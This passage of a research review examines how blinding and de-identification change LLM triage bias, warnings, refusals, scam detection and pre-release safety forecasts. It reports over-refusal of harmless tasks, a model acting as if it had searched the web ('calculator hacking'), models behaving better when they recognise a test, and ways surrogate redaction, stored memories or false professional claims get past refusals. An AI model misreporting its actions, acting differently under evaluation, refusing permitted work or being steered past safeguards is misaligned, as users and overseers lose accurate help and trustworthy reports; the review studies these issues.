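Walia and colleagues did not measure whether blinding changed charging decisions. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Goel and Nyarko, 2024) registered a randomized trial to test this, including whether blinding changes charging rates for everyone. The trial was planned to include up to a dozen prosecutors' offices in Missouri, Washington and California, according to *Could AI Help Make Prosecutors' Decisions Race-Blind?*, published by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research. Walia and colleagues report that a trial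 has finished but give no results.

In some places, blinding may have little bias to remove. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) compared similar cases in one jurisdiction and found that prosecutors charged Black and white people at about the same rate. The comparison could mislead if the cases differed in ways the researchers had not measured, and studies elsewhere have had mixed results. Walia and colleagues also suggest that prosecutors who cannot see a suspect's race might assume that every suspect belongs to the group they see most often, and so treat everyone equally but perhaps too harshly.

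### Triage without age or gender

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested blinding in medicine, using patient descriptions based on emergency records from a Boston hospital. Five models rated each patient's urgency on a five-level scale. The team made 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name.

The blind version omits the name, gender and age. The table shows how often the two members of a pair received different urgency levels. The ratio compares how often the woman was rated less urgent with how often the man was, so 1.00 means no overall preference. Agreement is the share of patients whose level matched the one hospital staff had given them.

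| Model | Pairs that differ: visible / blind | Women-to-men ratio: visible / blind | Agreement: visible / blind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% / 0.5% | 1.34 / 1.22 | 44.3% / 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.9% / 4.8% | 1.11 / 0.99 | 37.4% / 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% / 11.9% | 2.15 / 1.00 | 36.4% / 31.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% / 13.5% | 0.92 / 0.93 | 35.0% / 32.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% / 63.5% | 0.92 / 0.99 | 35.2% / 26.7% |

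Blinding worked well for Gemini, which became almost perfectly consistent and lost less than one point of agreement. Its blind ratio of 1.22 means little because it is based on fewer than 50 pairs. For DeepSeek, blinding removed a strong tendency to rate women as less urgent, but agreement fell by almost five points. When gender was visible, that tendency was strongest for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10.

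After blinding, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, but Nemotron still gave different levels to 63.5% of pairs. This suggests that it often gives different answers to the same text, so gender need not explain the 43.8% of pairs that differed before blinding. Young and Matthews conclude that all five models were sensitive to gender, because each gave different levels to more than 5% of the pairs, but they measured random variation directly only for Gemini, where it was 0.4%. DeepSeek's ratio is better evidence of bias than its share of differing pairs, because random variation should affect men and women equally.

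Fairness scores can also look good when a model is useless. When Young and Matthews told Gemini to reason step by step, it put 93% of patients in the most urgent category. Its fairness ratio was exactly 1.00, but its agreement with hospital staff fell to 17.8%. A biased model could still score well on agreement, because staff may also underestimate how ill women are and the model could copy that bias.

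The blind results don't show how much of the drop in agreement came from hiding the patient's age. A 75-year-old and a 25-year-old with the same chest pain have different risks of a heart attack. Young and Matthews therefore also tested a version that kept the age but hid the name and gender. DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25 in this test, and they suggest that age still contributed to the bias. The test can't establish this, because it compared the new version with the original description, which stated the gender and could have been the source of the remaining bias.

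Telling models to ignore demographics was less reliable than blinding. The instruction reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 without lowering agreement, but hardly changed DeepSeek's. With GPT-4.1 nano, the share of pairs that received different levels rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

### Medical advice without gender

Removing only the gender avoids the problem of a missing age, but it can still change a model's advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with ten physicians. One question was whether a patient should see a clinician in person, and the correct answer was the one most physicians gave for the original case. The table shows accuracy in percent.

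| | Original | Gender removed | Gender swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians | 94.0 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4 | 88.1 | 89.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.5 | 88.6 | 87.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.7 | 76.8 | 79.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 70.1 | 65.9 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 82.8 | 59.5 | 59.6 |

The physicians' score fell only slightly, while Qwen and DeepSeek lost 16 and 23 points. Missing information is unlikely to be the main cause, because swapping the gender, which leaves no gap in the text, lowered the models' scores almost as much. GPT-4o rewrote the cases for both tests, so the models may have been reacting to other changes in the wording. Testing this would require rewritten cases that keep the original gender.

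Gourabathina and colleagues had also removed cases that mentioned pregnancy, prostate problems and other topics specific to one sex, so their results provide little evidence about patients for whom gender matters most. For example, if a 28-year-old woman has sudden pain low in the abdomen and feels faint, a doctor would want to rule out an ectopic pregnancy, which grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. That danger is easier to miss if the account calls her only "a 28-year-old".

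### When a model assumes the missing sex

A model may also use a stereotype to guess a missing detail. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 50 case descriptions, written by the researchers, that did not state the patient's sex and in which sex should not have affected the initial diagnosis. The researchers asked four models from 2024 and early 2025 to label each patient male or female.

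GPT-4o mini chose "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. Medical specialty had a much larger effect. All four models labelled every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female and every cardiology patient male.

As with the résumés, forcing a choice made the models look more opinionated than they were. When they could decline to answer, GPT-4o mini always did, Claude did 84% of the time, Gemini 80% and DeepSeek 58%. Anyone using a model to fill in a form from a redacted record should therefore include "not stated" as an option.

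Tsintsiper and colleagues also asked the models for the five most likely diagnoses when the patient's sex was stated. The lists for men and women differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Some of these differences were probably random, since the lists became less similar at a setting that makes answers more varied. However, the study did not compare two lists for the same sex.

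The team did not ask for diagnoses when the patient's sex was missing, so it is unclear whether the models assume a sex without saying so when they give advice. If they do, deleting "woman" from a description of chest pain could make a model reason as if the patient were a man. That might counteract a tendency to take women's chest pain less seriously, but it could also make the model overlook a cause that is more common in women.

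## When redaction removes what a model needs to warn or refuse

A patient's sex changes which dangers a good answer about chest pain should mention. Many warnings and refusals depend on details like this. These details are often ones that privacy software hides, such as an age, an illness or the relationship between two people.

### Which warnings survive

The school nurse's message was "Anna Keller, 15, of Leeds, was prescribed isotretinoin on 3 March and thinks she is pregnant." A good answer warns that the drug can cause severe birth defects, so Anna should stop taking it and see a doctor at once. It also warns that because she is 15, the nurse has to consider whether someone has harmed her and which child-protection rules apply. The table shows which of these warnings a model could still give under four policies.

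| What the software hides | What the model receives | Birth defects | Child protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names only | [PERSON_1], 15, of Leeds, was prescribed isotretinoin on 3 March and thinks she is pregnant. | Yes | Yes |
| HIPAA's Safe Harbor list | [PERSON_1], 15, of [CITY_1], was prescribed isotretinoin on [DATE_1] and thinks she is pregnant. | Yes | Yes |
| Safe Harbor list and all ages | [PERSON_1], [AGE_1], of [CITY_1], was prescribed isotretinoin on [DATE_1] and thinks she is pregnant. | Yes | No |
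| Safe Harbor list and health details | [PERSON_1], 15, of [CITY_1], was prescribed [DRUG_1] on [DATE_1] and thinks she is [CONDITION_1]. | No | No |

Safe Harbor redaction removes little that the model needs here. Without the date, the model can't estimate how long Anna has been taking the drug, and without the city it can't name a local service, but the nurse knows both.

The last policy leaves the age but still removes both warnings, because each depends on a combination of facts. If the software hid only the drug, a careful model could still warn that some medicines harm a fetus and ask which one Anna takes. If it hid only the pregnancy, the model might still mention birth defects, since they are the drug's best-known danger. When both are hidden, nothing in the message suggests an emergency.

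Replacing the drug's name with a surrogate would be worse. Suppose the software replaces isotretinoin with amoxicillin, an antibiotic that doctors often prescribe during pregnancy. The model correctly answers that amoxicillin is generally considered safe for pregnant women. The software then restores the original drug name, as designed, and the nurse reads that isotretinoin is generally considered safe for pregnant women.

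### When the danger lies in who someone is

Whether a request is harmful can depend on whom it targets. Suppose a man asks for help with a message inviting Lily, whom he met in an online game, to meet him on Saturday, and mentions that she is 12. Hiding only names leaves her age in the text, as does following Safe Harbor, so the model can still refuse. If the redaction software replaces her age with [AGE_1], the online game is only a weak clue that she is a child. If it replaces 12 with 22, the request looks like one adult inviting another, so the model writes the message and the software puts Lily's name back in.

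A name can also be what makes a request harmful. Suppose someone asks for a realistic news report that a living politician has been arrested for fraud. A model that recognizes the name may refuse, or may label the text as satire. If the software replaces the name with an invented one, the request looks like a scene for a novel. Restoration then puts the politician's name into the finished report. So even a names-only policy, which kept both of Anna's warnings, can remove the reason to refuse. Someone who knew how the software worked could use it to get around the model's safeguards.

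The person at risk may be the user. If a 13-year-old asks for a diet of 1,000 calories a day, a good answer explains why that is dangerous for someone still growing and suggests talking to a parent or doctor. The model has less reason to give that answer if the age is redacted. Children may also reveal their age indirectly, such as by naming their school. Software that redacts the names of organizations would remove that clue even if it kept stated ages.

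### A gap or a false value

The placeholder [AGE_1] shows that an age is missing, so a model can ask for it or cover both possibilities in its answer. A surrogate age of 31 gives the model no reason to do either. Jathanna presents it as an advantage of surrogates that an attacker can't tell which details are false, but the model giving the advice can't tell either.

Software can also delete a detail without leaving a marker. "I'm 13 and want to lose weight" then becomes "I want to lose weight". The new sentence is still true, but it gives the model no reason to consider the user's age, so the model will probably answer as it would for an adult.

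False values can do harm that overall figures don't show. Suppose 100 people ask how much of a painkiller to take, and 10 of them are children. The software replaces each age with one drawn at random from the ages of all 100. On average, one of the 10 children still appears to be a child, and so do nine of the 90 adults. The model gives 10 answers suitable for children, the same number as with the real ages, but nine of them go to adults, and nine children are told to take an adult's dose.

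Surrogates don't have to be random. Moving each age by a year or two would keep most people in the right age group, although it would make some 17-year-olds appear to be adults. Choosing a false age from the same group would avoid that, but someone would first have to decide which ages matter for which questions.

There is fairly good evidence that false values do more damage than gaps. In the study by Liu and colleagues, invented health details lowered the quality of answers more than missing ones did. Models reading patient records also made more mistakes about age with random surrogates than with blanks.

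It is less clear that models use a visible gap. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, pointed out the missing information in Pal and colleagues' masked puzzles, while Mistral 7B sometimes invented it. But those puzzles can't be solved without the missing details, whereas a model can write a diet plan without knowing the user's age, so it has less need to stop and ask.

A system designed to ask for missing information can give safer answers. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAISE, a program that chooses which facts about the user to collect and postpones its answer until it has enough. RAISE asked an average of 2.7 questions per user and raised safety scores by 31.6% over the baseline model. An ordinary chatbot that sees a placeholder may not ask for the information it replaced.

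Asking the user's age also creates a problem for the privacy software. If the user answers "I'm 13" and the software lets that through, the provider receives the detail the software was meant to hide. If the software masks the reply, the model receives another [AGE_1] and still lacks the age. A generalization such as "under 16" would solve this if the software can produce one.

Jathanna's program, SurrogateShield, could mislead someone who urgently needs help by giving the model a false address. It normally keeps the user's street in a search for something nearby, but replaces the whole address if the message mentions domestic violence, HIV, abortion, mental health, shelters, immigration or substance abuse.

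Jathanna's reason, a serious one, is that even a city's name can help identify a vulnerable person who asks about such a subject. But a false city could lead the model to direct someone fleeing a violent partner to shelters in the wrong place, or to answer a question about abortion using the wrong state's laws. These harms are inferred from the program's design rather than observed, and Jathanna did not measure the quality of the answers to altered queries. If the program used [CITY_1] instead of a false city, the model could at least give a national helpline or ask which region the user is in.

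The program similarly replaces a statement of the user's gender with one that fits the grammar of the sentence, drawn from a small pool that includes "male" and "she/her". A woman who asks about sudden pain in her lower abdomen could therefore appear to be a man, and the model would have no reason to mention an ectopic pregnancy.

### Requests with and without the dangerous fact

A direct test of whether redaction suppresses warnings would give a model the same risky messages in their original form, with placeholders and with surrogates, and count its refusals, warnings and clarifying questions. Such tests are hard to find. Pal and colleagues, for example, measured only accuracy. Most of the evidence is therefore indirect and comes from studies that compare prompts with and without a personal fact, but don't replace the missing fact with a placeholder.

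In the closest study, *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models from 2024 thousands of requests about food, some of which mentioned that someone had an eating disorder. The table shows how often each model completely refused an ordinary request, such as "Can I eat butter?" or "Give me a one-day meal plan."

| Model | No eating disorder mentioned | Eating disorder mentioned |
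| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 46% |

Most prompts in the last column repeat a sentence from the middle column, such as "I want to eat well", and add one like "I have anorexia". Deleting the added sentence would nearly recreate the middle column, and almost all the refusals would disappear. The match isn't exact because in a small share of the last column's prompts, the user claims to be a doctor or asks on a friend's behalf.

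Llama's refusal rate also varied with the disorder named. Across all its prompts, it refused 82% of those that mentioned anorexia nervosa but only 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. Replacing either diagnosis with "an eating disorder" might therefore change the response, though Pucci and colleagues did not test this.

Answering was often worse than refusing. A clinician on the team reviewed 23 of Qwen's answers to ordinary requests with a risky context and judged 21 unsafe. The clinician judged every complete refusal in the sample safe. Still, a refusal is not always the best response to someone who asks whether they can eat butter. The eating-disorder specialists who advised the team wanted models to combine safety with empathy, and warned that pointing people to a factsheet may not be enough.

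*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced U-SafeBench, which covers a wider range of conditions. Its requests are harmless from most people but risky from the person described in an accompanying profile. For example, a pregnant user wants to buy beer, or someone with depression asks what dose of a sleeping pill is dangerous. The team also paired some requests with a harmless profile, such as a healthy adult man with no criminal record. The table shows how often models from 2024 or earlier refused.

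| Model | Risky profile | Harmless profile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 18.2% | 31.2% |
| Average of all 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The harmless profile works much like a surrogate. Claude refused only half as often when given a harmless profile, but on average the profile made almost no difference. The comparison is rough because the team used 1,507 requests with risky profiles and only 429 with harmless ones. A different mix of requests may explain why Gemma refused more often with harmless profiles.

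Hiding a user's illness does the most damage when the model would have used that information to warn the user or refuse a request, so redaction may do more damage as models get better at using it. When researchers told Claude to work out what it should avoid telling a particular user before it answered, its refusal rate for risky profiles rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, but this method requires Claude to see the profile.

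Some of the refusals that U-SafeBench rewards are debatable. One of its examples treats a question about how to start a fire quickly as unsafe if the user has a criminal record for arson. Someone with an old conviction may just want to light a campfire, so hiding the conviction might be fairer.

### New answers and re-scored answers

More recent models do use some personal context. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with different measures, testing GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions about health and money.

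In the first study, the questions contained nothing about the user. Another model, o3, scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile of the user and once with one. For highly vulnerable users, who might have a low income, a chronic illness and little support, the score fell from about 5 to about 3 when o3 had the profile.

The answers were identical both times, so the drop shows what a judge misses without the profile, not how the models would have answered if they had seen it. For example, a suggestion to skip breakfast might score 6 for an unknown user and 2 for someone who takes insulin. A model that knew about the insulin might or might not have given different advice.

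The second study tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question and having the models answer again. The score rose from about 3 to almost 4 for highly vulnerable users and changed little for everyone else. Even with five facts in the question, the answers for highly vulnerable users scored about a point lower when o3 had the full profile than when it did not.

This suggests, as a rough estimate, that hiding such facts lowers scores by up to one point out of seven for the people at greatest risk. The estimate depends on o3's judgment, which Kempermann and colleagues did not check against experts' judgment. They also added facts to bare questions instead of masking facts in real ones, so the models never saw a placeholder.

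The facts people expected to share were nearly the same as those professionals considered most relevant to safe advice. On health questions, the two groups' top five had 4.5 facts in common on average. A filter that removes such facts would therefore discard useful information that people are willing to give.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports a similar pattern for eight models that read images as well as text. Without the user's background, the models still identified visible hazards reasonably well, but they gave generic advice such as "consult a professional". They scored close to the minimum on personalization and on explaining how the hazard related to the user. The low personalization score is unsurprising, since the models had no information about the user.

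*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, only scored existing answers. It collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers in 5,657 health conversations, both with and without access to a profile drawn from each user's earlier conversations.

With the profile, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, depending on the country. About a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk became high-risk. The rise was largest for fitness advice, at 26 to 30 points. Exercise or fasting that is fine for a healthy adult can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or a recent operation.

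Part of the change may be noise. Many answers had scored 6 or 7 out of 7 without the profile, so random variation between the two scorings would lower more scores than it raised. A judge that has just read a list of illnesses may also look harder for problems. These effects are unlikely to explain the whole change, but no clinician checked the scores.

The judge identified the danger without names. A program on the volunteers' own computers had removed names and email addresses before upload, and the profiles left out identifying details but kept illnesses, habits and family circumstances. This supports hiding only direct identifiers, at least for health advice.

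However, keeping health details visible does not guarantee a warning. In the high-risk cases Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually already disclosed the relevant fact, sometimes in the same conversation. ChatGPT had used such facts to tailor its advice without adding a warning or a referral. Cases where the user disclosed the fact in an earlier conversation are weaker evidence, because the model may not have received it.

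### When personal details weaken a refusal

Personal details can also make a harmful request look legitimate. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent harmful requests to five models, with and without harmless stored memories of the user's hobbies, work and plans. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5% of the requests without memories and 24.5% to 29.3% with them, depending on the memory system. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure rose from 9.0% to between 21.4% and 30.9%.

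In one example, the memories show that the user enjoys hiking, and the model treats a malicious request as a question about campfires. The effect occurred mainly when the memories and the request were about similar subjects. Hiding the hobby would have removed the innocent explanation, but software that hides only names and addresses would not hide the hobby.

A fact about the user can therefore reveal a danger or disguise one. An ordinary request for a diet plan is risky if the user has anorexia, while a mention of hiking makes a risky request about fire look ordinary. A rule that hides all such facts will fail on the diet request, and one that leaves them all visible will fail on the fire request.

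Guo and colleagues suggest that abstract memories do less damage than detailed ones, which would be an argument for generalization, but their results only partly support this. Mem0, which stores more abstract memories, had the smallest effect on four of the five models. On GPT-4o, however, it led to more harmful answers than the more detailed A-Mem (27.1% against 24.5%).

False claims are a related problem because a model cannot check them. Pucci and colleagues report that falsely invoking a doctor, for example with "I am a doctor specialising in anorexia", raised the share of prompts Qwen answered from 48% to 94%.

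The comparison is misleading because the two groups contained different requests. The prompts that invoked a doctor all asked for a meal plan or a suggestion of what to eat. Most of the others asked for permission to eat a particular item, and Qwen refused those requests far more often. The paper's counts imply that Qwen answered about 98% of requests for plans and suggestions without a false claim, so invoking a doctor did not make it more compliant. Gemma completely refused 97% of the prompts that invoked a doctor. False professional claims may still work on other models. Software that hides job titles would remove those claims, but it would also remove the true ones.

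Demographic details can make models refuse harmless requests. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models simple tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was, and assigned the models personas that differed in race, gender, religion or disability. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised the refusal rate by 14 percentage points for Llama 3 8B and 13 for Gemma 2 9B. Refusal rates also varied by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one across all tasks and models.

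Newer Llama and Qwen models hardly ever refused, and the choice of task and model affected refusals more than the persona did. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas. Their experiment also provides little evidence about how models treat users who describe themselves, because a model may refuse to play a Black person without treating a Black user any differently.

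Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested what happens when users describe themselves. Each model used tools to attempt 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. The prompt contained either no information about the user, a short description of an ordinary job and hobbies, or the same description followed by "I have a mental health condition." The last two versions differ only in that sentence, so comparing them shows the effect of deleting it.

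| Model and tasks | No description | Job and hobbies | Mental health condition added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, harmful tasks refused | 48.9% | 52.8% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmful tasks refused | 94.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, harmless tasks refused | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

Most of the effects were modest, and some were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Mentioning the job and hobbies alone also made Claude refuse harmless tasks more often, so the illness did not account for all of the extra caution. Mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness instead did not consistently have the same effect.

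The mental health condition had no stated connection to the tasks, unlike anorexia in a request for a diet plan. Deleting the sentence that mentioned it led Claude to attempt 14 more of the 176 harmless tasks, but it also led GPT-5.2 to refuse 11 fewer of the harmful ones.

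## Finding scams, crises and unsafe behaviour in de-identified records

Models can also check records for signs of danger, such as scams in phone calls, suicide risk in interviews, or misbehaviour in another model's conversations. Organizations often de-identify these records first because they are full of personal details.

Suppose a caller tells a pensioner, "This is Daniel Wong from Harbour Bank. A thief is emptying your account. Move your savings to account 30417752 before 5 pm, and don't tell anyone." Replacing the details with placeholders turns the caller into [NAME] from [ORG] and the account number into [NUM]. The call is still an obvious scam, because no real bank asks customers to move their savings in secret. But if the caller only asks the pensioner to ring the bank back on a certain number, the main clue is that the number doesn't belong to the bank, and placeholders hide both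 the number and the bank's name.

| Detail | What it can show | What a placeholder leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of a bank | Whether the bank exists and works this way | The caller named an organization |
| Phone number | Whether it belongs to that bank | The caller gave a number |
| Name of a possible victim | Who is in danger | The writer mentioned a particular person |
| Time or place | How soon and where to act | The writer mentioned a time or place |

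Names, times and places matter most when someone threatens violence. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user's account without telling the police, and the user later carried out an attack in the town of Tumbler Ridge. After the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government to explain how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting, because a user planning violence may not discuss the "target, means, and timing".

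Redaction can remove the target and timing of a threat even when the user states them. "I'm taking my father's rifle to [ORG] on [DATE]" still shows a specific plan, and a reviewer with the key to the placeholders can look up the organization and date. If the software deletes those details without leaving a marker, the remaining text, "I'm taking my father's rifle", could be about a hunting trip.

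### Scam calls

Placeholders did little harm to scam detection in the best available test. In *One Size Fits All?*, Wang, Cheung and colleagues (2025) proposed MASK, a program that lets phone users choose how much of a call to hide before a model checks it. They tested four levels of hiding on transcripts of real Chinese phone calls, using models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives F1 scores for detecting scams.

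| What the model received | Identifiers removed | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5-Max | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original transcript | 0% | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Transcript with type labels, such as [NAME] | 100% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Short summary | 90% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Counts of selected keywords | 100% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
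| Counts of names, numbers and other identifiers | 100% | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The published scores are consistent with a test of 50 scam calls and 50 ordinary ones, so small differences mean little. With placeholders, GPT-4o missed one more scam than with the original text, and DeepSeek's results didn't change. Qwen caught all 50 scams, up from 48, but it also flagged six ordinary calls as scams, up from none.

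The models' explanations suggest why placeholders reduced scam detection so little. The explanations were based on impersonation, urgency and psychological pressure, all of which were still in the masked text. When the models saw only how many identifiers each sentence contained, three of the four caught just three scams each. The models often labelled a scam safe because nobody had mentioned an identity number or a bank card.

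Summaries were worse than placeholders at both removing identifiers and preserving evidence of scams. They left in about a tenth of the identifiers, and the models missed 11 to 14 of the 50 scams when reading them, compared with two or three when reading the originals. Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a phone, wrote the summaries. It was told to keep the main events, but it wasn't told to keep signs of a scam.

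Another way to protect privacy is to have a small model running on the phone check the original call. The best one tested caught every scam but also flagged 21 of the 50 ordinary calls as scams. Masking the transcript and sending it to a large model was much more accurate.

Wang and colleagues measured the 100% removal rate with the same kind of software that did the masking, so the check would probably miss the same names the masking missed. They also did not test surrogates. A false bank name paired with a false phone number could make an honest call look suspicious to a model that knows the bank's real number.

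*AI-in-the-Loop* (2025), another study of scam detection, removed usernames, locations and other sensitive attributes before its analysis, so its results cover only text without those details.

### Suicide risk in voices and court files

A voice can identify someone even if the recording contains no names. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-Based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents describing themselves. A standard clinical interview had classified 53% of them as at risk of suicide. The researchers disguised the voices in eight ways and trained a speech model to detect the risk from each version.

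Accuracy was 70.2% on the original recordings. It fell to 68.0% with RVC, a program that converts one voice into another, and to 65.8% with CosyVoice, which reads a transcript aloud in a new voice. Neither drop was statistically significant. The other six methods, including raising or lowering the pitch, all reduced accuracy significantly.

Both the words and the way people say them seem to matter. SparkTTS also reads a transcript aloud, but speech-recognition software got 33% of the characters wrong when transcribing its speech, compared with 2% for CosyVoice. This may be why SparkTTS did worse. RVC's speech was even harder for the software to transcribe, but it kept much of the original rise and fall in pitch.

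Cui and colleagues therefore averaged the risk estimates from the RVC and CosyVoice models, which raised accuracy to 69.2%. They conclude that combining methods nearly matches the original speech. But the comparison gives the combination an advantage, because averaging two models often improves accuracy by itself and only one model was used for the original speech. The test set also contained only about 122 recordings, so even RVC's drop is about three recordings, and the test could have missed a real loss of several points.

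Weaker disguises did not always preserve more accuracy. Voice-matching software had an error rate of 18.5% on the original speech and about 50%, no better than chance, on speech disguised with RVC or CosyVoice. McAdams, an older technique, was one of the methods that significantly reduced accuracy, yet the software's error rate on speech disguised with it was only 29.5%.

None of these methods removes identifying words, so if a girl names her school, the disguised recording still contains the name. The experiment therefore measures the loss from disguising voices, not from redacting words.

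In *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data*, Ledberg and Thalén (2025) removed identifying words from 10,842 Swedish court decisions about compulsory care for substance abuse by having a language model on their own computer summarize each one in English without the person's name or identity number. They then trained simple classifiers to find mentions of suicide attempts, which were in 8.5% of the files. The classifiers' score, which combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds, rose from 0.48 on the original text to 0.60 on the summaries.

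Anonymization probably did not cause this gain. The software that turned the text into numbers for the classifier had not been trained on Swedish, so translation alone may have helped. The summaries also followed a specific instruction to report suicide attempts, which put the relevant fact into a much shorter text. The scam summaries had no comparable instruction, which may explain why they made detection worse.

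Ledberg and Thalén also checked flagged names by hand, which kept disease names such as "Wernicke-Korsakoff syndrome" in the summaries.

### Hate speech with the target hidden

Whether a comment is hate speech can depend on whom it attacks. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could still judge comments with the target hidden, which the researchers hoped would make moderation less distressing. Eighty participants, mostly young adults without moderating experience, each decided whether to delete or keep 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group saw the comments in full. For another group, a grey box covered the target, such as "women" in a comment blaming women for Korea's downfall.

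| | Target visible | Target hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 79% | 75% |
| Hateful comments deleted | 62% | 54% |
| Average severity of hateful comments, out of 5 | 3.94 | 3.56 |

Only the difference in severity was statistically significant. Park and colleagues conclude that hiding the target did not harm accuracy, but with 20 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 12 percentage points to a gain of about 4. The drop in deletions means the average participant missed four more of the 50 hateful comments.

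Some of the covered words were themselves evidence, because Korean commenters use insulting nicknames for feminists and political parties. A grey box hides both the insult and its target. Replacing the nickname with a label such as [WOMEN] would remove only the insult, though the team did not test this.

A third group saw milder wording and a hidden target but could click to reveal the originals. Its accuracy was 79%, and it deleted 71% of the hateful comments, but again the improvement over the first group was not significant. Most members found the option to reveal the target helpful for moderating. Hiding the target did not measurably reduce fatigue or negative emotions.

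### Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses de-identified conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. The team takes a real ChatGPT conversation, cuts it off after one of the user's messages, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or lying about using a tool. After the release, the team repeats the check on the new model's real conversations.

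The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI first automatically removed "account-linked identifiers and identifiable information". The team also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models.

Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For banned content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused problems before.

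The correlation is high partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

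Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own old conversations again with personal details removed, and compared the new replies with the real ones. This comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the details, because differences could also come from tools that behaved differently or from the separate software that generated the new replies. The team mainly suspects the software.

De-identification could also hide misbehaviour without making the forecasts look less accurate. Suppose a user asks for insults about a classmate, and the software replaces the classmate's name. The checking model might mistake the reply for fiction. It would make the same error before and after the release, so the predicted and measured rates would agree, but both would be too low.

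### A benchmark of rewritten conversations

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. It published 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion, including disclosures about health and emotional distress. To protect the participants, a model rewrote every message, replaced names with consistent surrogates, and shifted each person's dates by a fixed amount.

Behnam and colleagues say they did not measure how the rewriting affected scores for finding earlier messages or writing replies, because this would require the original wording, which they have not released. But when the team made the benchmark, someone with access to the originals could have run the same tests on both versions and published only the scores.

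The effect could be large for some methods. In one test, a keyword search ranked a needed message from far back in the conversation among its top five results only 25% of the time. If a user wrote "the flat" in two messages and the rewriting changed one to "my apartment", the search would lose a match that existed in the real conversation. A method that picks the most recent messages would not be affected, because the rewriting kept their order.

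### Whether placeholders look like a test

Models sometimes behave better when they recognize a test. A conversation full of labels such as [PERSON_1] might look artificial and so make a model seem safer than it is.

In the deployment simulation, GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of the real, de-identified conversations to be tests, compared with at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. De-identification could therefore have caused at most about one in 20 real conversations to be mistaken for tests. However, many ChatGPT conversations contain few personal details, so the rate could be much higher among those with many replacements.

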